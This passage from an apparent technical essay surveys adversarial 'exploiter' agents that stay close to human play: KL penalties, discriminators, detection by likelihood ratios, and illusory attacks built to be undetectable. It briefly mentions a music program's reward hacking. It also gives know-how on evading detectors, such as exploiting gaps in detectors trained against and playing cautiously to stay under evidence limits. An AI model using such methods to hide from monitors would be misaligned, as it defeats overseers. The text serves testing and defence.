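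*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses the second order, training driving agents for 20 billion steps with a penalty of KL(human‖policy). The human distribution comes from a model fitted to recorded driving. These agents are not exploiters, so the weaker requirement may be enough for them. An agent that drives for its own benefit probably gains little from actions no driver has ever taken, while an exploiter often gains most from them.

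That paper also computes the penalty in the situations the agent reaches, not in the recorded human ones. This matters for exploiters too, because a penalty applied only to positions from human games would let an exploiter play normally in those positions and diverge freely in all others. The drawback is that the penalty then depends on the human model in positions where few people have played.

### Casper's football agents

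Casper tested a penalty of this kind on adversaries in a simulated football game with eleven players a side. One agent controls a whole team by choosing among 19 actions for whichever player is active. The learners (called victims in the thesis) trained for 20 million steps. Ordinary adversaries, which were not required to look normal, trained against them for 15 million steps and then beat them by 11.9 and 10.8 points per game.

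While learning to beat one victim, each "insidious" adversary also had to imitate a benign player, meaning an agent that had learned to play football without targeting anyone in particular. Casper used the other victim as the benign player, mirroring the pitch so that it could play on the opposite side. The experiment used no human data, so it tests whether an adversary can stay close to a reference policy, not to human play.

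At each step the agent received a game reward and an imitation reward based on the KL divergence from the benign player. Casper rescaled both to mean zero and variance one, then weighted the game reward at 75 percent and the imitation reward at 25 percent.

The adversaries neither played effectively against the victims nor imitated the benign player well. Two variants also gave the adversary estimates of the victim's next action and of how well the victim was doing, but they failed too.

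The KL divergence becomes very large when the second policy in the formula gives almost no probability to an action that the first policy takes, and some values in training exceeded 10^25. Casper capped them at 10, but thought that their irregular distribution might still have distorted the combined reward. The rescaling could have made this worse. If a few extreme values account for most of the variance, dividing by it shrinks the difference in penalty between decent and poor imitation to almost nothing. Rescaling also means that the penalty per nat changed whenever the spread of the values changed, so the effective λ was never fixed.

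The figure of 10^25 suggests a numerical fault, or a network whose raw outputs had become extremely large, more than it suggests behavior very unlike the benign player's. The standard 64-bit number format cannot store a positive probability much below 10^-323, which limits the size of the logarithm to about 745 nats. The thesis's pseudocode also lists the divergence as the imitation reward, with no minus sign. This is presumably a notation error, since it would give an agent more reward for imitating worse.

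Another part of the thesis gives a better reason to distrust KL divergence as a measure of imitation. Casper trained several agents mainly to copy a player, with a quarter of the weight on that player's own game rewards, and checked how often each copy's most likely action matched the original's. Two copies matched 67 percent of the time, and two made with a different method matched 36 and 27 percent of the time. Yet one of the poor copies had almost the same KL divergence as the good ones, and the 36 percent copy had a higher divergence than the 27 percent copy. These agents were trained to match actions, not to reduce the divergence.

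The football result is weak evidence about the trade-off between exploiting and imitating. If the penalty had simply been too strong, the adversaries would have imitated well and played harmlessly. They did not imitate well, so training probably failed. Each condition also had only two runs, and the victims were poor players that beat untrained agents by only about 3 points per game. Casper planned to replace the KL divergence with the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each action and can never exceed 2. A later paper, *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022), studies adversaries that can see inside the network they attack, an idea Casper had also tried in the thesis.

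### Search that stays close to a human model

Penalties for diverging from human play have worked much better in programs built to play well. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) wanted programs that were both strong and human-like. They weren't trying to exploit a particular opponent, so their results show how the penalty behaves but don't measure how much it reduces an exploiter's gains.

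In chess and Go they used Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero and Leela. The search explores one line of play at a time, and at each position it picks the move with the highest sum of estimated value and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves to which the network assigns a higher probability, and it shrinks as the search revisits them. A constant called c_puct scales the bonus. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) showed that the share of visits each move receives approximates the solution to a problem of the kind described above, which balances estimated value against a penalty for departing from the network's probabilities.

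When the network is a human-play model, c_puct therefore does the work of λ. A very large value reproduces the human model and a value near zero picks whichever move has the highest estimate. Jacob and colleagues let Maia examine 50 lines per move and measured how often its top choice matched the human move:

| Model | No search | c_puct 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
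| Maia 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go model, professional games | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

The standard error is about 0.1 points or less, so most of the gains are real, although the smallest, for Maia 1100, is close to the noise. Maia's developers had earlier found that search makes its predictions worse, but they used the settings of a normal engine, which keep the search only loosely tied to the human model. With a tighter tie, a little search improves the predictions, especially for the strongest players, as it did for Allie.

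Playing strength rose at the same time. Over 1,000 games per setting, some versions of the search won more than 90 percent of games against the human model without search and predicted people's play better than that model did. For some settings, then, there was no trade-off between strength and resemblance to human play.

Chess players try to find good moves, so tilting a human model toward good moves corrects some of its errors. Tilting the model toward exploit value probably won't make it more accurate, because club players are mostly not trying to find the moves that would most confuse one particular opponent.

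Jacob and colleagues built the penalty directly into piKL-HedgeBot, a program that plays "no-press" Diplomacy. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight over 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. Everyone writes down orders and reveals them at the same time, and players need one another's support to make progress. In the no-press version, they cannot send messages. The program repeatedly adjusts each player's policy in response to the others', using the objective J from above with an imitation model as the reference policy.

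The tests measured the program's score against six copies of the imitation model and its accuracy at predicting human orders. At λ = 0.1, the program predicted people about as well as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5 percent in score and 6 percent in accuracy. In games among a mixed pool of eight programs, where an average player would score 14.3 percent, it scored 32.9 percent. The strongest unpenalized search scored 31.3 percent and the imitation model 7.9 percent.

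In Diplomacy, a small penalty improved the score. Comparing the penalized and unpenalized optimum in a fixed position would not predict this improvement. The other players' behavior depends on shared habits of cooperation, and a program that accounts for those habits does better among players who follow them.

The chess search and the Diplomacy program put the two policies in opposite orders in the divergence. Jacob and colleagues say in a footnote that they changed the order to make the mathematics and programming easier, and that the exact form had not proved critical for their purposes. That is reasonable for programs whose reward seldom favors bizarre moves, but it is less reassuring for an exploiter, as the rook shuffle shows.

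### Diplodocus and a range of penalty weights

Using a single λ means treating all players as equally close to the imitation model. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with a range. Its program, Diplodocus, assumes that each player has one of several penalty weights, from 0.0001 to 0.1 in the version that played, and that nobody knows which. The higher a player's weight, the more closely it follows human habits and the less it looks for the best move.

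Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose one set of orders gives a player an expected score 0.01 higher than another. Under the formula for π*, that difference raises the odds of choosing it over the other by about 10 percent at λ = 0.1, by a factor of 2.7 at λ = 0.01, and by a factor of about 22,000 at λ = 0.001. At λ = 0.0001, the human model has little effect unless the options are almost equal in value.

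Diplodocus plays with the lowest weight, 0.0001, on every turn except the first, when it uses 0.01 so that its openings are varied and resemble those of people. The low weight lets it depart fairly freely from human play, while it models the other players as staying closer to human habits. The human model also influenced training, because Diplodocus learned to evaluate positions from games in which the penalty applied to all players.

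Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions of Diplodocus. Diplodocus-Low mixed penalty weights (λ) of 0.0001 and 0.1 in training, and Diplodocus-High mixed 0.01 and 0.1. They also trained BRBot, the closest thing to an exploiter in either Diplomacy paper. BRBot learned with no penalty on its own play (λ = 0) while the other six players followed the imitation model almost exactly, so it approximates a best response to a model of human players.

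All of these programs entered a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one. A fourth program, DORA, had learned by playing itself, without any human data.

| Program | Score against other programs | Score in the human tournament | Elo rating and rank among 43 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% ± 1 | 27% ± 4 | 181, 1st |
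| Diplodocus-Low | 29% ± 1 | 26% ± 4 | 152, 3rd |
| BRBot | 18% ± 1 | 23% ± 4 | 119, 6th |
| DORA | 13% ± 1 | 13% ± 3 | −20, 32nd |

The margins are one standard error, and each program played 50 games against people. Bakhtin and colleagues say the tournament alone doesn't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot, though the larger set of games between programs showed a difference in the same direction.

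They give two reasons why BRBot might do worse. A best response to an imitation model learns to exploit blunders that the model makes but people mostly don't, and it overfits to the model's other quirks. The previous section described both problems with stand-ins, and a club player's exploiter trained only against Maia would face them too. Letting the stand-in search for better moves some of the time, with several penalty weights, might remove some of the false weaknesses, but it might also remove a few real ones, since people do blunder.

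The Diplomacy work also shows that starting from human play isn't enough. Another program, DNVI, began as a copy of the human policy and then trained by self-play without a penalty. It got worse at predicting human moves as training continued, and it scored 15 percent against other programs, barely more than DORA. Diplodocus-High kept most of the human model's accuracy while its score rose.

### AlphaStar's league

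AlphaStar combined, on a large scale, exploiters with a penalty for diverging from human play. It plays StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight, choosing from around 10^26 possible actions at each decision. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 percent of ranked human players.

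Every agent began as a copy of a policy trained on human games, drawn from 971,000 recordings of players in the top 22 percent. The agents then trained against one another in a league, where they regularly added frozen copies of themselves as opponents. The league had three kinds of agent:

- The three main agents, one for each of the game's factions, trained against themselves and every past player, with more games against opponents that beat them often.
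- The three main exploiters trained against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- The six league exploiters trained against all past players, to find weaknesses shared by the whole league.

Training penalized each agent when its action probabilities differed from those of the human-trained policy. When an exploiter added a frozen copy of itself to the league, the system could also reset the exploiter to the human-trained policy, and it then looked for a new weakness. The main agents earned extra reward for following the order in which a human player had constructed buildings and units in a recorded game.

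The penalty was mainly meant to help the agents find strategies. A player who has learned to fight with ground troops will do worse at first if they build aircraft, because using aircraft well takes thousands of correct actions. Random trial and error almost never finds the whole sequence. Penalizing divergence from human play keeps the agent using such strategies long enough to improve them.

To see how much the human data contributed, Vinyals and colleagues added its uses one at a time and measured the agents' Elo ratings:

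| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Starting from human play and then training without the penalty added only 84 points over plain imitation. Keeping the penalty during training added another 380, which on the usual Elo scale means scoring about 90 percent against the version trained without it. DNVI had the same problem in Diplomacy, so in two very different games, starting from human play helped little unless something also kept the agent close to it.

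This doesn't contradict the proposition in *Sharpening the Spear*, because the proposition compares the best possible policies with and without a penalty, and training on a game as large as StarCraft stops far short of either. *Sharpening the Spear* also argues that moving toward the expert helps an adversary that is still worse than the expert and may hold it back once it is better. Similarly, an exploiter with a penalty could find more weaknesses than one without, if the unpenalized one spends its training on hopeless strategies.

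AlphaStar's exploiters also started as copies of the human-trained policy, so their divergence was initially zero, whereas Casper's adversaries started untrained and had to learn football, imitation and exploitation together. AlphaStar's penalty was also a separate term in the training objective, so the training procedure could compute directly how to reduce it instead of inferring this from a noisy reward. Either difference might explain why AlphaStar's exploiters trained successfully and Casper's adversaries didn't, but nobody has tested them separately on the same task.

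The exploiters made the main agents stronger. A league of main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. But the experiment on human data used a simplified setup with one map, one pairing of factions and only main agents. It measured how the penalty affects an agent that is trying to win in general, but not how many weaknesses the penalty helped exploiters find or caused them to miss.

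## Penalties for unnatural or detectable behavior

A KL penalty needs a model that gives a probability to every action a person might take. Designers who have no such model, or have one but don't trust its small probabilities, can instead score the exploiter's behavior directly and penalize it when it looks wrong. The score can measure naturalness, meaning how well the behavior fits what people do, or detectability, meaning how reliably an observer can tell the exploiter from an ordinary opponent, given what the observer sees. An exploiter can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

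### Natural moves that give the exploiter away

The 3...Nd4 trick from the first section is a natural move, since people do play it. Suppose they play it in one of every hundred games that reach the position. An opponent who plays it once attracts no attention. But if players chose independently in each game, an ordinary opponent would play it in three such games in a row only about one time in a million.

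Some people, however, have a favorite trap. Suppose 1 percent of players always play 3...Nd4 and the rest never do. The average is the same, but a randomly chosen person now has a 1 percent chance of playing it every time, whether over three games or thirty. However many games an observer watches, this move alone can raise the odds that the player is the exploiter rather than a person by at most a factor of 100. An observer who compares the exploiter with an average player will be far too confident.

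An unnatural move can also go unnoticed. A beginner may assume that a pointless rook shuffle has a purpose she doesn't understand, while her coach would immediately recognize it as unnatural.

Whether play counts as natural depends on which people it is compared with. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) discusses an early version of Alan Turing's test in which the game was chess and the human had to be "a rather poor" player. The paper argues that weak players rely more on searching through moves and strong players more on recognizing familiar positions, so a machine that searches is harder to distinguish from a weak player than from a strong one.

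The form of the penalty matters too. Suppose the designer scores each move's unnaturalness by its surprise, −ln τ(a), where τ(a) is again the probability that the human-play model gives to move a. The exploiter then maximizes

Σ π(a)·[ v(a) + λ·ln τ(a) ]

This is the KL objective without its entropy term, so nothing rewards variety and the exploiter plays its best-scoring move every time. With the four moves of the previous section and λ = 0.15, trap C scores highest, at 0.30 + 0.15·ln 0.09, or −0.061. A scores −0.077, D −0.091 and B −0.131. People play C 9 percent of the time, so a single C is natural, but two in a row are 123 times as likely from this exploiter as from a person who chooses independently each time.

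*Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) studies attacks that change the actions a machine carries out. It finds that always doing the same thing in the same situation is generally not the best way for an attack to stay hidden.

### Scoring naturalness

A discriminator is a classifier that learns from examples of human play and of the exploiter's play to estimate the probability that a new example is human. If it sees equal numbers of both and learns perfectly, its score for move a is

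s(a) = τ(a) / ( τ(a) + π(a) )

Therefore, ln( (1 − s(a))/s(a) ) equals ln( π(a)/τ(a) ), the quantity that KL divergence averages, so one could compute the KL penalty from a perfect discriminator without a separate model of human play. In the four-move example at λ = 0.3, this discriminator would give trap D a 15 percent chance of having been played by a human and move A a 56 percent chance.

*Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (2023) trains a discriminator to judge the motions of a simulated person whom a robot is helping. The simulated person gains reward when the robot does badly and loses reward for moving unlike a normal user. Raising the penalty weight from zero shifts the person's behavior from outright sabotage to ordinary cooperation. The paper focuses on the middle of this range, where the motions appear natural and the robot still fails. *Adversarial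 Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) similarly uses a learned model of human driving to reward natural behavior in a simulated driver that tries to cause collisions.

A discriminator learns to reject only the kinds of unnatural play in its examples. If the exploiter's early games were full of rook shuffles, the discriminator may learn to detect them, and an exploiter that shuffles its king instead will get a good score. One remedy is to keep training the discriminator as the exploiter changes.

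*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) trains a program to choose chords during live music. The program's ordinary reward had shortcuts that produced unrealistic music, so the researchers added a reward of −ln(1 − s), where s is a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a chord sequence is real. A sequence with s = 0.5 gets 0.69, and one with s = 0.01 gets only 0.01. If the discriminator improves too fast, nearly everything the program tries scores close to zero, and the program can't learn which changes would help. The researchers therefore adjust the discriminator's training according to the program's recent success against it.

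Hand-written rules are easier to understand. A designer might subtract 0.1 points whenever the exploiter moves a piece back to the square it has just left. The exploiter can avoid this penalty by returning the piece through a third square, which wastes even more time. The rule also penalizes something real beginners often do, which is to move a piece and then change their minds, so following it can make the exploiter less like the people it is supposed to resemble.

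The remaining option is to use a judge. According to *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025), the most common way to assess whether a game agent is believable is a version of the Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine from a person. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that such a test measures what people think about the machine's behavior. In chess, a machine might do better on the test by making deliberate mistakes, because its strength would otherwise expose it. An exploiter could make those mistakes where they would do little harm to its chances of winning and reserve accurate play for its traps.

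Comments from people who played the chess model Allie show what judges respond to. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, a player rated 1640 called Allie very human-like because it resigned when a person would and played worse as it was losing. Another player wondered whether its errors were "calculated blunders" and found them unrealistic. A player rated 2004 thought its least human trait was its willingness to trade pieces when already a piece down. People might often play any one of those trades, so a score based on single moves would probably miss the pattern. An exploiter that learned from such comments could resign at the right moment and avoid trades when behind, while keeping all its traps.

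A language model could judge far more games than people can, but this would also give the exploiter many more chances to find unnatural play that the judge misses.

*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a study that measures naturalness and detectability separately. Participants see part of a game, guess which of the two players is the AI, and rate human-likeness from 1 to 5. They explain their choices in their own words, and two people independently sort the explanations by whether they mention tactics, long-term plans, style or nothing definite. A naturalness penalty could use the ratings and a detectability penalty could use the guesses, but the two penalties might favor different bots.

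### Detection as a hypothesis test

An observer trying to tell whether an opponent is an exploiter must choose between two hypotheses: the opponent's moves come from the human-play model, or they come from the exploiter's policy. The observer can err by accusing an ordinary person, which is a false alarm, or by failing to notice the exploiter, which is a miss.

At λ = 0.3, the exploiter in the four-move example plays a trap 25 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for people. An observer who flags a player after seeing one trap catches a quarter of exploiters and wrongly accuses a tenth of ordinary people. Flagging only trap D cuts false alarms to 1 percent but catches just 6 percent of exploiters. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the best possible test compares how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis and flags the player when the ratio passes a threshold.

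Over several decisions the ratios multiply, if the decisions are independent. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds that it is the exploiter fall to 0.79 of what they were, and each B reduces them to 0.93. Each C multiplies them by 2.1 and each D by 5.8. It is easier to add logarithms:

L = Σ ln( π(a_t) / τ(a_t) )

where a_t is the move at decision t. When the exploiter is playing, L grows on average by KL(exploiter‖human) per decision, here 0.113 nats. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to ln 100, or 4.6 nats, so an observer who starts with even odds needs about 41 such decisions. If each game contains one, that is 41 games. At λ = 0.1, two decisions are enough, and at λ = 1 the observer needs more than 700.

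The figure of 41 is an average, and results vary widely. After 41 decisions, the standard deviation of L is about 3.5 nats, and about one time in ten the evidence will still suggest that the opponent is human. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) uses KL divergence to measure how well an attack hides because the actual error rates are generally hard to compute. It warns, however, that KL divergence may not be suitable over a limited period.

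Few observers start with even odds that an opponent is an exploiter. If one opponent in a thousand is an exploiter, then after evidence of 100 to 1, the opponent is still about ten times as likely to be a person. The observer needs about 102 decisions to be 100 to 1 confident that the opponent is an exploiter. This calculation assumes that the observer knows the exploiter's exact probabilities, which is the worst case for an exploiter that wants to hide. An observer who knows only how people normally play will usually need more decisions.

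A limit on divergence per decision doesn't keep an exploiter hidden indefinitely, because evidence accumulates. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) makes this point about attacks on machines that steer by sensors. If the divergence grows steadily, a detector may eventually find the attack, however slow the growth. The paper therefore counts an attack as hidden only if all the evidence it ever produces would let even the best detector do no more than slightly better than guessing.

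### Who is watching

The club player sees only her own games. If she plays the exploiter five times in an evening and each game has one decision like the one above, she gets less than 0.6 nats of evidence on average. Even if she knew every probability, that much evidence would give odds of less than 2 to 1.

An outside observer, such as a coach, may do better by comparing games from several students. People who judge poorly alone can do much better when someone pools their verdicts. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports on an online game in which more than 1.5 million users chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model of the time. Users correctly guessed which it was in 68 percent of games, but in only 60 percent of games against a bot. If half of the games were against bots, users must have mistaken about 24 percent of human partners for bots. At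 those rates, about 16 independent guesses about the same bot would on average give odds of 100 to 1 that it was a bot.

Software can examine every game on a site, including details that players rarely study, such as how long each move took. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents* presents a detector of this kind, which learns to distinguish bots from people using only recorded data.

The amount of data can matter more than the observer's skill. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) calculates separate divergences for an operator who examines all the altered measurements together and one who checks them locally. An exploiter that plays one game against each of 41 people gives each person only 0.113 nats of evidence, or odds of 1.1 to 1. The site that hosts the games can combine the evidence from all 41 and reach odds of 100 to 1.

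*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) notes that comparing an agent's actions with its normal ones is a good way to detect an attack, but that in many systems nobody else can see those actions. Even in chess, where players see every move, they can't see how often the opponent would have chosen a different one.

Detection is also useful only if it leads to a response. In Gleave and colleagues' robot experiments, anyone could see that the blocker lying on the ground was behaving abnormally, but the runner had no way to use that information and still fell over.

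### Illusory attacks

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies how much harm an adversary can do to a machine that acts on sensor readings if the adversary has to stay hidden. The adversary changes what the victim observes. This is only an analogy to a chess opponent, who can't alter what the club player sees except by making a move.

They define an ε-illusory attack as one that makes the victim's expected reward as low as possible while satisfying

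KL( normal histories ‖ attacked histories ) ≤ ε

A history is the full sequence of the victim's observations and actions, so the limit applies to accumulated evidence. The victim is assumed to run the best possible test, which adds up log ratios. When ε is zero, the attack is "perfect", and no test of the history can do better than guessing.

Because this divergence takes normal histories as its first argument, limiting it to ε doesn't rule out events that never happen normally. With ε = 0.1, an attack could show the victim an impossible reading in about 9.5 percent of episodes, and one such reading would prove that something was wrong. The problem disappears when ε is zero.

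Their simplest example has a single step. The world is in a rare state with probability 1/3 or a common state with probability 2/3. The victim observes the state and chooses between two actions. Without an attack, it earns 1 on average. That average fits a payoff of 2 for the right action in the rare state, 1/2 for the right action in the common state, and 0 for a wrong action.

An unrestricted adversary always shows the victim the wrong state, so the victim earns 0. But the victim observes the rare state two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, and about 20 episodes are enough to give 100-to-1 evidence of an attack. The perfect attack always shows the wrong state when the true state is rare, but only half the time when it is common. The victim then observes the rare state one-third of the time, as it would without an attack. It chooses correctly in only half of the common cases, so it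 earns 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/6. This attack is statistically undetectable and still does five-sixths of the unrestricted adversary's harm.

Franzmeyer and colleagues then ran tests on four simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), holding a pendulum upright, and moving two simulated bodies, Hopper and HalfCheetah, to the right. They gave each victim a detector trained on normal episodes and set its threshold so that about 3 percent of normal episodes would raise a false alarm. The table shows the victim's reward and, in brackets, the share of episodes the detector flagged. The ordinary attack is an earlier method with no limit on detectability.

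| Task | No attack | Ordinary attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |
| Hopper | 958 (3%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |

In CartPole, the adversary did almost as much harm when it hid as when it didn't. In the other three tasks, the ε-illusory attack did 66 to 71 percent as much harm as the ordinary attack. The perfect attack's results varied much more, at 96 percent in CartPole, 85 percent in Pendulum, 61 percent in HalfCheetah and only 16 percent in Hopper. Staying hidden often reduced the harm only slightly or moderately, so a victim couldn't rely on it for more protection.

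The last two columns aren't directly comparable, because the perfect attack was allowed to change the readings by more. In Pendulum it did more harm than the ε-illusory attack, which couldn't happen if both were the best possible attacks under the same limits.

Nearly harmless tampering can also be easy to detect. In CartPole, the detector flagged another, earlier attack 87 percent of the time, although the attack lowered the victim's reward only from 500 to 485. This attack had a tighter limit on how far it could change the readings. A detection rate, whether high or low, is therefore a poor guide to harm.

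The zero for HalfCheetah is odd because the detector flagged normal episodes more often than attacked ones. The attacked readings may have been more regular than real ones. A detector that flags only unusual readings will miss this, just as a check for strange moves will miss a bot that always plays the most popular move.

The researchers also showed 42 short videos of CartPole and Pendulum to ten graduate students, who had to say whether each system was the same as the one in an introductory video. They marked 81 percent of the videos with the ordinary attack as different, compared with 32 percent of those with the ε-illusory attack and 34 percent of those with no attack. The gap between the ordinary attack and the rest is large, but the study doesn't prove that people can't detect illusory attacks, because ten participants are too few to rule out a modest difference. The participants also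 misjudged about a third of the normal videos and saw only ten frames of each CartPole run. Someone who worked with the system every day might notice more.

Detectability quickly becomes hard to calculate exactly, because each step depends on the entire history before it. Jain's master's thesis, *Illusory Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), extended the exact calculation to two steps. For the larger tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues used an approximation and set ε according to their detector's sensitivity, so "undetectable" for those tasks means undetected by that detector.

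The one-step result doesn't transfer directly to chess. The perfect attack could do harm because the victim couldn't compare what it saw with the real state, but the club player always sees the true position. If the exploiter's move probabilities matched those of people in every position, given the game so far, it would do no more harm than an ordinary opponent.

A chess observer who records only part of what happens can be in a similar situation. Suppose a trap is available in rook endings and knight endings, which come up equally often. People set it 9 percent of the time in both, but the club player falls for it only in rook endings. An exploiter could set it 18 percent of the time in rook endings and never in knight endings. Its overall rate would still be 9 percent, so an observer who only counted traps would find nothing, but the club player would face the trap twice as often in the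 endings where she falls for it. An observer who also recorded the type of ending would reach a likelihood ratio of 100 to 1 in favor of the exploiter after about 69 positions.

### When the penalty rewards concealment

A detectability penalty makes the exploiter avoid whatever a particular observer can recognize. If the observer knows human play well and sees everything, the penalty comes close to the KL penalty and limits how far the exploiter can depart from ordinary behavior. If the observer is the learner herself, the exploiter is penalized only for what she notices, so the least experienced players would get the least protection. When a novice can't tell trap D from an ordinary move, playing it incurs no penalty, so the exploiter plays it every time and gains 0.60 points, as it would without a detectability penalty.

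A limit on total evidence has another weakness. Suppose the designer stops the exploiter once the evidence against it reaches 100 to 1 on average. The next table shows, for the four-move example, how much more exploit value the exploiter gains by then than an ordinary player would.

| Penalty weight λ | Decisions until 100 to 1 | Extra exploit value by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.8 points |
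| 0.3 | 41 | 2.4 points |
| 1 | about 740 | 8.8 points |

Under a limit on total evidence of non-human play, a more cautious exploiter can do more damage in the end. For small departures from human play, halving the departure halves the gain per decision but cuts the evidence per decision to about a quarter. The exploiter can therefore play about four times as long before reaching the limit, which roughly doubles its total gain. As a result, the limit protects someone who plays a few games much better than someone who plays hundreds.

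Concealment can still be useful in an honest test. If the club player knows her opponent is hunting for her weaknesses, she may slow down and check every capture, and the test will miss the mistakes she normally makes. She could agree beforehand to face exploiters in some games and learn which ones only afterwards. When the learner is a machine, engineers often want to find hidden failures, such as the assistive robot's failures when its user moves naturally.

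The same calculations can help a defender. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* calculates the least detectable attack that holds a victim's average reward to a given level. An engineer can use that attack's detectability to compare policies for the same machine and choose the one that makes harmful attacks hardest to hide.

Whether the penalty protects the learner depends a good deal on how the designer uses the detectors. If the exploiter trains against every available detector, it learns to use the gaps it finds, and no detector is left to reveal them. A designer can keep one detector out of training and use it only to check the finished exploiter. That detector should use the type of position and the learner's results as well as the moves, because an exploiter that aims its traps at one person may look normal to a detector that only counts moves.

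Unlike an outside observer, the designer also has access to the exploiter's move probabilities. After a game, the program can compute ln(π/τ) for each of its moves and show the club player the moves it was much more likely than people to choose. She would see that her opponent was nearly six times as likely as a clubmate to set trap D, and could decide whether the trap was worth studying.

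## Restricting which actions the exploiter may take

A penalty discourages unusual moves, but an exploiter will still play one if it gains enough from it. A designer can instead forbid such moves entirely. Many chess programs do this with illegal moves. Before the network's outputs become probabilities, the program sets the output for each illegal move to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. Programmers call this an action mask, and they can easily extend it to legal moves that they don't want the exploiter to play.

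A mask removes a move no matter how much the exploiter would gain from it, but it does not penalize the moves that remain. In the four-move example, suppose the designer forbids every move that people play less than 5 percent of the time. This removes Trap D and lowers the exploiter's maximum gain from 0.60 to 0.30 points. Trap C, which people play 9 percent of the time, is still available, and the exploiter can play it every time without penalty.

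Always playing C diverges from human play by ln(1/0.09), or 2.4 nats. The penalized exploiter at λ = 0.1 diverges by almost exactly as much and gains 0.43 points. A mask alone is therefore a poor choice for a designer who wants the most exploit value for a given amount of divergence.

The designer can also combine the two. The formula for the best penalized policy still works if the human probability of every forbidden move is set to zero first. In the four-move example, the expected exploit value is then:

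| Penalty weight λ | Penalty only | Penalty and 5% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| 0.3 | 0.106 | 0.076 |
| 0.1 | 0.431 | 0.195 |
| No penalty | 0.60 | 0.30 |

When the penalty is strong, the exploiter rarely plays D anyway, so the cut-off changes little. But at λ = 0.1, it removes more than half of the exploit value.

### Probability cut-offs

A cut-off needs a human-play model, as a penalty does. Overstating a tiny probability can ruin a KL penalty, but it does no harm with a cut-off as long as the estimate stays below the threshold. A 5 percent cut-off removes D whether the model's estimate is once in 100 games or once in 100,000.

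Errors near the cut-off matter much more. If the model wrongly gives D a probability of 6 percent, D becomes available and the exploiter can gain 0.60 points again. If it gives C a probability of 4 percent, both traps disappear and the exploiter can gain at most 0.05. The same errors would change a penalty gradually.

A fixed percentage cut-off is also stricter in some positions than in others. If people spread their choices evenly over 25 moves in a quiet middlegame, each move is chosen 4 percent of the time, and a 5 percent cut-off would leave the exploiter with nothing to play. The designer could instead keep every move that is at least a tenth as likely as the most popular one, or keep a fixed number of the model's top moves. Carlson found that strong players nearly always choose one of Maia-3's top 16 moves, so a limit of 16 would probably exclude very little of their play. But many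 positions have only about 30 legal moves, so this limit would still allow about half of them, including plenty of traps.

Cut-offs that look generous for one move become strict over a whole game. If the permitted moves cover 95 percent of what people play in every position, the chance that a person stays within them for 40 moves is 0.95^40, or 13 percent. The other 87 percent of players make at least one move that the exploiter is not allowed to make.

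A cut-off hides the weaknesses that only rare moves expose. Whether this matters to the club player depends on how often she meets those moves and how many points she loses to them. In the four-move example, she loses an average of 0.048 points to an ordinary opponent. Trap D accounts for 0.006 of this (1 percent of 0.60), so the cut-off hides an eighth of her average loss. However, the same cut-off applied in every position could hide many rare traps that each lose her little but together lose her several games a year.

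### Soundness floors

A soundness floor forbids moves that are objectively worse than the best one by more than a set amount. A strong engine estimates the exploiter's probability of winning after each legal move, and the mask removes any move more than, say, 2 percentage points below the best. The mask would probably remove the 3...Nd4 trick from the first section.

The floor doesn't use a human-play model, so errors in that model can't affect it. But it also doesn't measure whether people would play a move. It allows a pointless rook shuffle that loses nothing, as well as a move that only an engine would find.

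In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) measured how much soundness an engine has to give up to make a weaker player make mistakes. They wanted to build strong engines that work well with weak partners, but one of their engines comes close to being an exploiter.

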